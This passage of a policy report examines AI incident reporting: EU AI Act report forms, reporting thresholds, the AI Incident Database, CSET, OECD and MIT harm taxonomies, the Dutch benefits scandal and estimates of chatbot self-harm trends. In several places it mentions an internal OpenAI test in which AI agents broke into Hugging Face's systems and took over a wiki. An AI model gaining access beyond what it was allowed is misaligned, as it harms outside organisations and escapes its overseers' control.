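The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December 2026, although Fischer and Presta describe its actions as an investigation. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had already sent such requests, which are a preliminary step, to more than 30 AI companies by the start of September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

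### What the Commission's forms ask for

The European Commission has written a separate form for each of the two reporting duties. The form for high-risk systems is a draft titled *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). The form for general-purpose models came out on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

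| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start and end, date of detection, and date when the company realised it had to report | Start and end, with approximations allowed |
| Harm | Eight tick-boxes, including "All other reportable incidents", and a description | Description of the harm and of the victims or affected group |
| Scale | Estimated number of users affected | No separate count among the listed items |
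| System | Name, purpose, model, serial number, batch, software and firmware versions | The model involved and the evidence of its involvement |
| Events and response | Description of what went wrong, its effects and the company's actions | Chain of events, the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities |
| Cause | Likely causality, then root causes in the final report | Root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs and any failures of safeguards |

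Much of the high-risk form seems to come from product safety. It has boxes for serial and batch numbers, and in one place the provider is called a "manufacturer". Serial and batch numbers help a regulator trace a faulty insulin pump. They are less useful for an online recruitment system that has no serial number and may change every week, although the regulator could still use the software version to identify which release was running.

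The form's only measure of scale is the number of users affected. In recruitment, the user is normally an employer, and the applicants who miss out on jobs may never see the software. A provider could therefore accurately report one affected user, and 3,000 rejected applicants would go unrecorded unless it mentioned them in the description. The form also has no box for how many people the system was used on, so an authority that learned of 3,000 wrongful rejections would not know whether the system had assessed 4,000 people or four million.

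On both forms, companies give the dates of an incident as a range. Neither the high-risk form nor the Commission's draft guidance explains what the end date means. For the Hugging Face break-in, the end date could be the day Hugging Face stopped the intruders, the day OpenAI ended the test or the day OpenAI fixed the weakness that let them out. Two companies could therefore report very different durations for similar events. The deadline for the Code's final report depends on when the company resolves the incident, which could be later than all of these dates.

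The high-risk form has separate entries for when an event started, when it was detected and when the company realised it had to report it. The form does not apply to the Hugging Face case, but these distinctions would have been useful there because a single date would have hidden a delay. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but the company connected its test to the break-in only in July.

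Companies explain causes mostly in free text. On the high-risk form, they describe the likely cause in the first report and the root causes they found in the last one. They also say whether they have reviewed their risk assessment and whether it is still adequate. There is no list of possible causes, so an official who wanted to know how often poor training data led to discrimination would have to read every report.

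The general-purpose form covers the model in more detail. According to act legal, companies describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. OpenAI's decision to turn off its models' filters does not clearly fit either category, because the filters did not fail and no attacker bypassed them. OpenAI could still mention the decision as a contributing factor.

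A company can send its first report on a general-purpose model without a root cause analysis. This makes a five-day deadline more realistic, but early reports may contain little about why the incident happened. act legal would also expect the form to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The high-risk form has boxes for this, including one for a final report on an incident that turned out not to be reportable.

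Both reporting systems are meant to make it easier for developers to report honestly. The high-risk form states that a report is not a conclusion that the AI system failed or caused the incident, and the Commission takes a similar position on general-purpose models. However, act legal doubts whether that principle will hold in practice.

### The case for a high threshold

The Commission argues that without its focus on serious incidents, authorities could receive reports that require no action from them. Companies also worry about the cost of complying. In a 2025 letter about California's approach to AI, OpenAI asked readers to imagine how regulations might have slowed the state's aerospace industry during the Space Race. It wanted California to let companies follow federal and global safety arrangements.

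This argument is stronger for high-risk systems than for frontier models. Many companies could be providing recruitment tools and credit models by 2027, and a national authority has only seven days to take appropriate measures after receiving a report. Article 55 and SB 53 apply to far fewer developers, so officials could read more reports from each one.

EU law sets lower reporting thresholds in other fields. Under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, organisations in sectors such as energy and water must report incidents that could cause severe disruption, even if they have not yet done so. They send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. This weakens the claim that regulators cannot handle reports of near misses, though it does not prove that the same rules would work for AI.

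Confidentiality is another argument for a high threshold, since a detailed report could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, or help someone sue. But California already keeps incident reports out of public records, so it could require more of them without publishing them. Companies would still have reason to fear the regulators who read them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general announced an investigation. GovAI suggests testing legal protections for companies that report early and candidly, alongside mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during internal use.

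A high threshold also makes it harder for lawmakers to achieve one of their aims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks, so that California can make policy without acting too early or waiting too long. A loss of control that injured nobody would be useful evidence, but the state normally receives a report of one only if the deception clause applies.

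The best argument for a narrow rule is that it is clear. A company can usually tell whether someone has died, while "increased risk" is easy to dispute. But the current rules are not very clear in practice. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission after its agents took over a German wiki, although Hennis could not find an outcome in Article 3(49) that obviously fitted. It filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

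A list of observable events, like the one in aviation, could make the reporting duty clearer and broader. If the list included an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as soon as it connected the attack to its test, whether or not anyone was injured.

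## Harms that are not single events

Most incident schemas are designed for incidents with definite start and end times, a location and identifiable victims, such as a car crash or a mistaken arrest. AIID editors look for a specific event, the EU's forms have fields for start and end dates, and Article 73 reports go to the country where the incident happened.

Paeth and colleagues searched the AIID for cases that editors had struggled to fit into this pattern. Some had unclear timing. Others involved one failure repeated many times, or harm spread so thinly across society that nobody could identify a particular victim. A case can have more than one of these problems.

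### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often over small mistakes such as a missing signature, and ordered them to repay large sums in childcare benefits. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority began using an algorithm in 2013 to select applications for investigation, and the algorithm gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

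The AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* gives all of this a single date, 1 September 2018, though several others would be just as reasonable.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The first year in which parents wrongly lost benefits, according to DutchNews.nl, although Amnesty International dates the benefits scheme itself to 2005 |
| 2012 | Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children, receives a demand to repay benefits going back to 2008 |
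| 2013 | The tax authority adopts the algorithm |
| 2018 | The public learns of the scandal |
| 2019 | The last year in which parents wrongly lost benefits, according to DutchNews.nl |
| January 2021 | The Dutch cabinet resigns |
| November 2026 | A court holds the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children |
| End of 2027 | The government's target for offering extra compensation to everyone entitled to it |

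The choice of start date affects who counts as a victim of AI. Leysner's letter came a year before the tax authority adopted the algorithm, so the algorithm cannot have prompted it. Yet her story opens one of the six news reports attached to the AIID record, which attributes the false accusations to the algorithm. Amnesty International calls the algorithm a "small but important" part of a scandal that also involved harsh rules and aggressive debt collection. Two of the other five news reports are about a separate welfare algorithm that the city of Rotterdam used.

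It is even harder to say when the harm ended. The court ruling, which Blik op nieuws reported in *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, came at least seven years after the authority stopped cutting off benefits. The government may also miss its compensation target. In September 2026, the foundation that handles many of the claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, the work would last until about the middle of 2029.

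Even the number of victims is in dispute. One news report in the AIID record gives a figure of 26,000 families, and another gives more than 20,000 parents. Compensation records do not provide a reliable count either, because the finance ministry paid at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to an investigation by the newspaper NRC, summarised in the NL Times article *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

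Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between treating the scandal as one event and treating the harm to each family as a separate incident. A chart of AI incidents by year shows a single case in 2018 if the scandal has one record, but with one record per family, it would outnumber everything else in the AIID by about 15 to one. A better compromise would be one record with a date for each stage, an estimate of how many families were affected and a note of who disputes it.

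Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem and often have no clear location either. The AIID has one record for Russia's long-running use of AI in many countries to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and another for a Russian deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. A researcher who counts both may count some of the same activity twice. Editors often have little choice, because journalists tend to describe a whole campaign without enough detail to separate its parts.

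### One failure, repeated many times

Many people use the same AI system, so one fault can harm many of them in nearly the same way. Paeth and colleagues give the example of machine translation, which can make the same sexist assumption for anyone who enters a similar sentence. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations and has 100 million conversations a day. It would give such advice 100 times a day, and a newspaper might cover one case.

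The AIID counts Tesla crashes unevenly. Some crashes have their own records, while one record covers a US government investigation into Tesla's Autopilot system after more than a dozen fatal accidents. News reports often lack the technical details editors need to tell one crash from another, so the number of incidents depends partly on whether journalists wrote about the crashes individually.

Repeated failures also make it harder to say which system was involved. A company may update its model several times while the failures continue, so a record that names one version could be wrong about the others. The AIID lets people add repeats of a known incident to its existing record as "variants", but someone still has to notice and submit each one.

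### YouTube and election fraud

*Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, 2022) examines whether YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US presidential election. In late 2020, the researchers recruited more than 300 Americans and asked how worried they were about fraud. Each participant started from a randomly chosen video and followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation, so that the researchers could separate the algorithm's influence from the participants' own choices.

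Each participant saw about 400 recommendations. The most sceptical received about 12 for videos about election fraud (roughly 3%), and the least sceptical received four (roughly 1%), according to *YouTube More Likely to Direct Election-Fraud Videos to Users Already Skeptical*, an account from CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the study.

It is hard to say who was harmed. The study counted recommendations, so it cannot show whether anyone became more suspicious of the election. Some participants may have welcomed the videos. If there was harm, much of it probably fell on people who never saw them, such as election officials or voters whose neighbours no longer accepted the result. Paeth and colleagues argue that if polarised political debate is itself a harm, the recommendations endangered society.

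The AI Incident Database's *Incident 348* nevertheless names a harmed party, "YouTube users skeptical of US election results". It gives the date as 1 November 2020, two days before the election. The one-sentence description says that YouTube recommended fraud videos disproportionately to sceptics, but leaves out the 12, the four and the 400. A researcher would need those figures to compare YouTube with another platform, or with itself four years later.

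Paeth and colleagues think databases should include cases like this, although such cases are among the hardest to analyse. They found a related difficulty with CSET's labels, which separate tangible harm, such as injury, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. Annotators often could not tell whether intangible harm had definitely occurred or only might have.

### What twelve records stood for

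Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and their results show how badly these problems can distort a count. For each matching record, a language model estimated the lowest and highest number of cases the record might represent.

The two matches in 2024 were both suicides, so they represented two cases. The 12 matches in 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

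| Matching records in 2025 | What they described |
|---|---|
| 6 | One person's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts |
| 3 | Safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful responses |
| 3 | Composite accounts of a wider problem |

One composite record was based on an American Psychological Association warning about chatbots on Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters. The other two composite records account for nearly all of the increase. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters, found on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide.

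These records measure different things. The OpenAI statement is about people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT responded badly. The assessment is about chatbot characters, and the safety tests may not have involved anyone in distress. Their sum therefore has no clear unit. Parts of it could also be too high, although Mengesha and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on the real number of harmful conversations.

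There were also only two matches in 2024, too few to establish a trend. The researchers' own procedure is to draw no conclusion if either year has fewer than three, but they still describe the AIID figures as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate.

Composite records also affect the counts for other kinds of harm. The AIID had 13 records matching deepfake investment scams in 2024 and 21 in 2025, but the upper estimate of the number of victims in those records rose from 1,101 to 970,166.

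### Why counts need exposure

Even a perfectly consistent count would not show whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The number of records depends on three things:

records = opportunities for harm × share that go wrong × records per harmful case

In the self-harm case, AIID matches rose sixfold while exposure tripled and the share of conversations that went badly fell to about 0.56 times its earlier level. The equation therefore implies that records per harmful conversation rose about 3.6 times. On these estimates, the whole rise in matches came from heavier use and more reporting. An analyst with only the record count could not have separated the three factors.

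### A method for estimating trends

To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues start with a question that has four parts:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to possible harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period to compare

For chatbots and self-harm, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a response that encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year.

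The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, ideally from a direct measurement such as a complete register of crashes. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest, the analyst makes no estimate.

Finally, the analyst divides harm by exposure in each period and compares the results. There are four possible trends.

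| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: more people face a growing danger | Concentrating: fewer people face a growing danger |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: more people face a shrinking danger | Receding: fewer people face a shrinking danger |

A case is "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too weak to determine either trend. In the researchers' calculations, a change of less than about 5% also counts as too small to classify.

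These labels describe the direction of change but don't measure the amount of harm. The number of victims can rise during a "mitigating" trend if use grows quickly enough.

### Applying the method to chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues found no direct measurement, so they built their estimate from several sources. They first used ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic to estimate how many people in the US used any chatbot each week. The figure rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

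They then applied a rate that OpenAI stated in October 2025: about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the number of such users was about 51,000 a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end. Over each full year, the rate gives 4 million and then 12 million conversations, which is the threefold rise in exposure.

To estimate how many conversations went badly, they used OpenAI's assessments of its own models, which implied that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these shares month by month gives the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations. The number of harmful conversations therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, which makes the trend "mitigating".

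The researchers also tested how sure they could be of that label. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew thousands of random values from those ranges. Harm per conversation fell in about 82% of draws and rose in about 14%. They treated the difference, 68 percentage points, as a measure of confidence in the direction. They divided that 68% between the two trends, with 58.6% for mitigating and 9.8% for escalating, and assigned the remaining 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

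These weights look more precise than they are. The calculation treats harm and exposure as independent, but the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's percentages. If they overestimated the number of conversations, they overestimated harm by a similar proportion, and the error mostly cancels out in the ratio of harm to conversations. The fall in that ratio therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's percentages.

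OpenAI's figures come from conversations it described as challenging, so typical conversations may have gone better. It published no figures for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is partly a guess. The assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT also matters more for 2025, because ChatGPT's share of use fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. Companion chatbots are a particular concern because they are popular with teenagers and their designers often make them agree with users. A separate estimate for teenagers could point in the opposite direction.

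Harm seems to have grown until the summer of 2025 and then dropped sharply when OpenAI introduced better models, but comparing whole years shows only an increase. By the same arithmetic, about 31,000 conversations a week went badly in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025, although seven times as many people were using chatbots by then. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

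### When better data exist

The method works better for self-driving cars. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the industry publishes estimates of how far its cars have driven. Relevant crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4. The researchers gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%, though they had to extrapolate the 2025 mileage, mainly from figures published by one company, Waymo.

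The researchers could not classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition because the evidence was too weak. AIID records suggested that the number of cases had risen, but nobody systematically collects figures on how often state and local police use the technology. The researchers also could not classify deepfake investment scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because attackers do not announce how many people they target and many failed attempts go unreported.

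"Unclassifiable" can still be a useful answer because it shows what data is needed. For facial recognition, requiring police forces to publish how many searches they run would help more than another hundred news reports about wrongful arrests.

### Slow harms

Some possible harms from AI develop too gradually to produce an incident. A person may come to depend emotionally on a chatbot over several months, or a doctor may slowly lose the ability to read scans without AI. Mengesha and colleagues argue that surveys and data from companies are better suited to harms that are widespread, diffuse or private. The table gives examples of what researchers could measure.

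| Slow harm | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Ask the same users each year whether they have tried and failed to cut down; record chatbot use when patients seek mental health care | Lonely people may be more likely to start using chatbots |
| Loss of skill | Test professionals regularly with their AI tools switched off | Staff turnover and changes in training also affect scores |
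| Erosion of trust | Repeat the same poll questions, alongside studies of what algorithms recommend | Politics and news events also affect trust |

Existing surveys mostly measure use. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from spring 2025 in which 52% of US teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, and 12% said they used them for emotional support. In another, from October 2025, 35% of US adults under 50 said they used AI at least weekly for mental health support. These figures are good evidence of exposure, but they cannot show how many people became dependent on AI or whether it helped them.

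A survey can also estimate how many cases official records miss. In research quoted by the US Federal Trade Commission, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, which suggests about 20 victims for every complaint. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and victims of deepfake scams may complain more or less often.

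A hospital can count admissions for self-harm, but its staff will not know whether a chatbot played a part unless someone asks the patient or reads the conversation. AI companies have the conversations but may not know what happened to the user afterwards. Linking the two sets of records would help, but it would mean sharing very private information.

Unlike surveys, incident records can still show how a harm developed. Several of the best-known chatbot suicide cases, for example, involved thousands of messages, which suggests that safety tests should include very long conversations. Incident records can also reveal a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not identify new ways that AI causes harm, because an analyst has to name the harm before estimating it.

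The records would need to be much more complete to improve the estimates for known harms. Even the highest AIID figure for 2025, about 110,000 cases, is less than 3% of the estimated 4 million harmful conversations, so using it as a lower bound rules out almost none of the plausible range.

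## Categories of harm in incident forms and risk taxonomies

Before anyone can count a kind of harm, someone has to decide which records belong to it. One incident can cause several kinds of harm. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) gives the example of a facial recognition system that flags women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers as likely shoplifters more often than other people. Whether a researcher later finds this incident under a given heading depends on whose categories the annotator used.

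The table below compares categories from CSET, the OECD and the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects more than 1,700 risks from 65 published frameworks.

| Scheme | Likely labels for the shoplifting system |
|---|---|
| CSET's AI Harm Framework, as applied to the AIID | Intangible harm: differential treatment based on a protected characteristic |
| The OECD's harm types, which CSET's proposed reporting form also uses | Human rights, psychological and economic harm |
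| MIT's domain taxonomy | Discrimination and toxicity: unequal performance across groups |
| MIT's causal taxonomy | Caused by AI, unintentional, after deployment |

Someone who searched for psychological harm would find this case only under the OECD's types.

### Tangible and intangible harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes the framework CSET built after labelling about 100 incidents in the AIID. The framework requires four elements for an AI harm: a person, place or thing affected; a harm or a reasonable chance of one; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. CSET does not count the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi as an AI harm, because staff had caused it by not setting the brakes after a maintenance check.

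Annotators then decide whether the harm is tangible. A broken arm, a dented car and a lost wage are tangible, because an outsider can check that they happened. Intangible harm includes discrimination, damage to a reputation and mental suffering. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker can see the child cry but cannot see the harm itself, and a child who does not cry may still have been harmed. One case can involve both kinds, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the families' debts were tangible and the unequal treatment of immigrants was intangible.

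The framework also distinguishes harm that happened from harm that could have happened. Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light and drives through it.

- If it hits a pedestrian, CSET calls this a harm event.
- If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss.
- If nobody is near the junction, it is an issue, because the same fault could hurt someone later.

Dixon and Frase use the words differently, although CSET also published their paper and Heather Frase is an author of both documents. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that ignores a stop sign when no other cars are at the junction. Under the 2023 framework, that would be classed as an issue. A count of near misses could therefore vary greatly depending on which CSET document the annotators had read.

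When CSET applied its framework to the AIID, it dropped the distinction between actual and possible harm for intangible cases, because news reports rarely gave enough detail to tell them apart. It also tracked only three intangible harms of special interest: harmful content such as hate speech, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Under these rules, a hiring tool that rejected hundreds of women can get the same label as one that researchers only showed to be biased.

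CSET's definition of AI also excludes some cases. For decades, American doctors used a formula for kidney function that adjusted for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients. The formula probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. The case is in the AIID, but CSET does not count it as an AI harm because the formula is not an AI system.

These exclusions change the totals. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give one count for all incidents CSET labelled and another for those that meet its definition of AI harm. Incidents in education fall from 15 to 6, and those in health and social work from 15 to 7. Incidents involving racial bias fall much less, from 43 to 37.

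### The OECD's criteria and CSET's proposed form

The OECD's framework is meant to let governments exchange incident reports. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AIID, the OECD's own incident monitor, its system for classifying AI and its portal for product recalls. They kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three of the four, or if it supplied an essential detail that the others missed. That left 29 criteria. Seven are mandatory, including the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to the incident.

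This method favours facts that existing forms already record. A fact missing from all four sources, such as how many AI agents took part, could not be included. The cuts were also uneven. The law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, lists nine criteria for basic details such as the title and description, down from 14, and four for the harm itself, down from 17. The last nine, down from 36, cover the data, the model, its task and any other information.

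For a mandatory reporting form, CSET has proposed a longer set of components. Dixon and Frase took their seven types of harm from the OECD, whose list they judged the most comprehensive of those they reviewed:

- physical
- environmental
- economic and financial, which includes damage to property
- reputational
- public interest, which covers critical infrastructure and the "social fabric"
- human and fundamental rights
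- psychological

A reporter can choose more than one type of harm, which suits the shoplifting case, but some of the types are very broad. A reporter could record both a power cut and a campaign of fake political videos as harm to the public interest, and would give a burnt-out house the same label as an emptied bank account. Dixon and Frase suggest adding a written description, which would help someone reading a single report more than someone counting thousands.

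The form's most useful addition is a set of seven severity factors. The table applies them to the Dutch scandal.

| Factor | What it could record about the Dutch scandal |
|---|---|
| Remediability | Whether compensation could restore families to at least the position they were in before |
| Level of severity | Debt, lost homes and the removal of children |
| Distribution | The heavier burden on people without Dutch nationality |
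| Exposed population size | An estimate of how many parents and children suffered |
| Duration | How many years each family lived with the consequences |
| Optionality | Whether parents could challenge or correct the algorithm's output |
| Frequency | How often the same family received a wrongful demand |

Dixon and Frase define "exposed population size" as an estimate of how many people the incident adversely affected. The name is misleading because this is a count of victims rather than of everyone exposed.

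### MIT's domain and causal taxonomies

MIT's categories were created to organise risks that researchers had written about, and others later applied them to incidents. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by kind into seven domains, such as "privacy and security" and "malicious actors and misuse", each with narrower subdomains. The version in the AIID has 23 subdomains, while Sidhu and colleagues count 24 in the repository itself.

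The causal taxonomy has three parts: whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each part has an "other" option. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for 988 incidents.

| | Most common label | Next most common | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | AI: 699 | Human: 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 | Intentional: 416 | 12 |
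| Timing | After deployment: 958 | Before deployment: 22 | 8 |

The first two rows imply that at least 127 incidents were classed as both intentional and caused by AI, even if all 281 incidents with a human cause were intentional. "Intentional" covers any expected result of pursuing a goal, including a person's goal in programming a system to deceive. A deepfake scam could therefore be recorded as intentional and caused mainly by AI, although the intention was the criminal's. A reader who saw only the two labels could easily conclude, wrongly, that the AI had decided to hurt someone.

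The timing labels don't fit the Hugging Face break-in well. Deployment means that end users, and not just developers, are using a product. The attack happened during an internal test and involved both a released model and an unreleased one. "Before deployment" describes the test and the unreleased model but not the released one. "Other" is probably the safest choice, but it would leave out this combination, which a regulator might want to know about.

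### Severity, reversibility and victims

The schemes differ most in what they can record about the consequences for people.

| Scheme | Severity | Reversibility | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's labels in the AIID | No overall rating, but annotators record details such as the number of injuries | No category | A specific victim for tangible harm; a describable group for intangible harm |
| OECD framework | A mandatory criterion | An earlier OECD report discussed it as a dimension of harm | "Affected stakeholders" and violations of human rights |
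| CSET's proposed form | Seven factors with no overall score | Remediability | The people and organisations affected, and whether they used the system |
| MIT's taxonomies | None, though a separate tracker adds a score | No category | No category, though some labels imply a group |

The EU's form for high-risk systems counts only affected users, which in the shoplifting case would be the shops. CSET's proposed form would also cover the shoppers whom guards stop at the door, and would record that they were not users. The OECD's term "stakeholders" could also include the shoppers, but a report that 500 stakeholders were affected would not show how many had chosen to use the system.

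CSET's lower standard for victims of intangible harm is useful when nobody can name the victims. For example, searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up Google ads for criminal record checks. Annotators can record the affected group without finding anyone who lost a job because an employer saw an ad. If they required a named victim, they could not label much of the discrimination in the database as harm.

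Reversibility is different from severity, though the two are easily confused. A bank can refund a large mistaken payment within a day, while a small false entry in a police file may harm someone for years. Dixon and Frase define remediability as the ability to restore people to a situation at least as good as before. This definition covers only whether a remedy is possible, so a regulator would also need to know whether anyone had provided one. The Dutch families have already waited years for theirs.

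Neither CSET paper combines these facts into a single severity rating. Hoffmann and Frase left both severity and the spread of harm to later work, and Dixon and Frase note that people judge severity differently in different legal and social settings. Those differences are a sensible reason to publish the factors separately. A score of 3 out of 5 is easier to chart, but readers can't tell from it whether one person died or a thousand people lost a week's pay.

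### The AIID and AIAAIC have few fields in common

Even when two databases record the same event, their fields may not match. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AIID and AIAAIC using data from May 2024 and found only six compatible fields.

| In both | Only in the AIID | Only in AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Incident number, title, description, date, deployer and developer | Parties harmed or nearly harmed | Type, release year, country, sector, system name, technology, purpose, media trigger, issue, transparency, external harms and internal harms |

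A researcher studying harm to patients in British hospitals could filter AIAAIC by country and sector, but it had no separate field for victims. The AIID had such a field but none for country or sector. Merging the two would still have left the record incomplete, because neither had a field for severity or cause.

AIAAIC's harm fields also mix "external" harms to individuals, society or the environment with "internal" harms to the reputation, operations, finances or legal position of the organisation involved. At the time, only AIAAIC's premium members could see this data.

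*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, a later comparison by the same two researchers, lists five matching fields instead of six because they no longer count AIAAIC as having an incident summary. The AIID now has a field for the systems involved, which corresponds to AIAAIC's system names. If AIAAIC has kept its columns, the overlap today is six or seven fields. Matching fields do not always hold equivalent information. For example, AIAAIC lets users filter by year, while an AIID record has a full date.

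CSET's labels fill some of the AIID's gaps by including the sector, but annotators have to add them one incident at a time.

### How many incidents have labels

In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents in the AIID with CSET's harm labels and 188 with labels for the cause of failure, at most 29% and 25% of the database. CSET reports that it annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when it stopped. Some of those labels may not have reached the public database by the time of the count.

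CSET's labels cover a smaller share of incidents as the database has grown. By September 2026, incident numbers were near 1,700 and the labels covered somewhere between 13% and 18% of incidents. No incident added since mid-2024 has them, which leaves out the Hugging Face break-in and the chatbot suicide cases that news outlets reported in 2025.

Hoffmann (2025) says in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that CSET did not choose the labelled incidents at random, so they do not represent even the AIID of that period. A researcher can use them to study how discrimination happens but not to estimate what share of AI incidents involve it. For a later project, Hoffmann drew a random set of 200 incidents to check whether patterns from the earlier work still held.

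Language models now do much of the labelling. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that reads the raw reports and assigns MIT's categories and a severity rating based on CSET's taxonomy. Mylius ran it on the whole AIID in spring 2025. The database's MIT page lists 988 incidents, a count that probably dates from about then and covers around 58% of today's incident numbers.

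The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates severity across ten types of harm from 1, "negligible", to 5, "catastrophic", using criteria that its designers tried to make measurable. Software now uses news reports to produce the kind of severity scores that CSET's researchers had left for later work. These reports often lack the necessary facts, and a model can score an incident even when it has no way to determine how many people were hurt because no journalist found out.

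### Human disagreement and automatic labels

Mylius called the classifier a proof of concept, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident view* carries a warning that users are looking at a language model's output. The classifier's measured accuracy depends partly on whose answers it is compared with, because human annotators do not always agree on the right one.

At CSET, two annotators labelled each incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and a random selection went through a further check. The annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more about intangible harm. In one case from October 2020, a Scottish football club used an AI camera that kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the broadcast a disappointment, while others might say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress, which would make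 it a harm.

Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions, examples and questions reduced this variation but did not remove it, partly because annotators drew on their own cultural and personal experiences. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) also warns that tangible and intangible effects are harder to separate than they first appear.

A fair test of automatic labels would therefore start by measuring how often two people agree. A model that matched 80% of CSET's final labels would be doing poorly on deaths if annotators agreed on 98% of those labels, but well on emotional distress if they agreed on only 75%. Some of the data for such a test already exists, because the AI Incident Database hosts one annotator's labels as a separate set, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*.

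One overall accuracy figure would hide these differences. A classifier could also score well by getting the many deepfake scams right while failing on rarer harms that researchers know less about.

### Emotional reliance on a chatbot

If a widower talked to a chatbot every night for a year and gradually stopped seeing his friends, CSET's annotators would find no tangible harm, because he had not lost money or suffered an injury. Their version of the framework for the AIID has no separate category for psychological harm, although Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that it matters and suggest that later versions could add it.

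The OECD's harm types would at least let someone label the harm as psychological. CSET's proposed form could add how long it lasted and whether the man was able to stop, but it would not establish when ordinary use became harmful.

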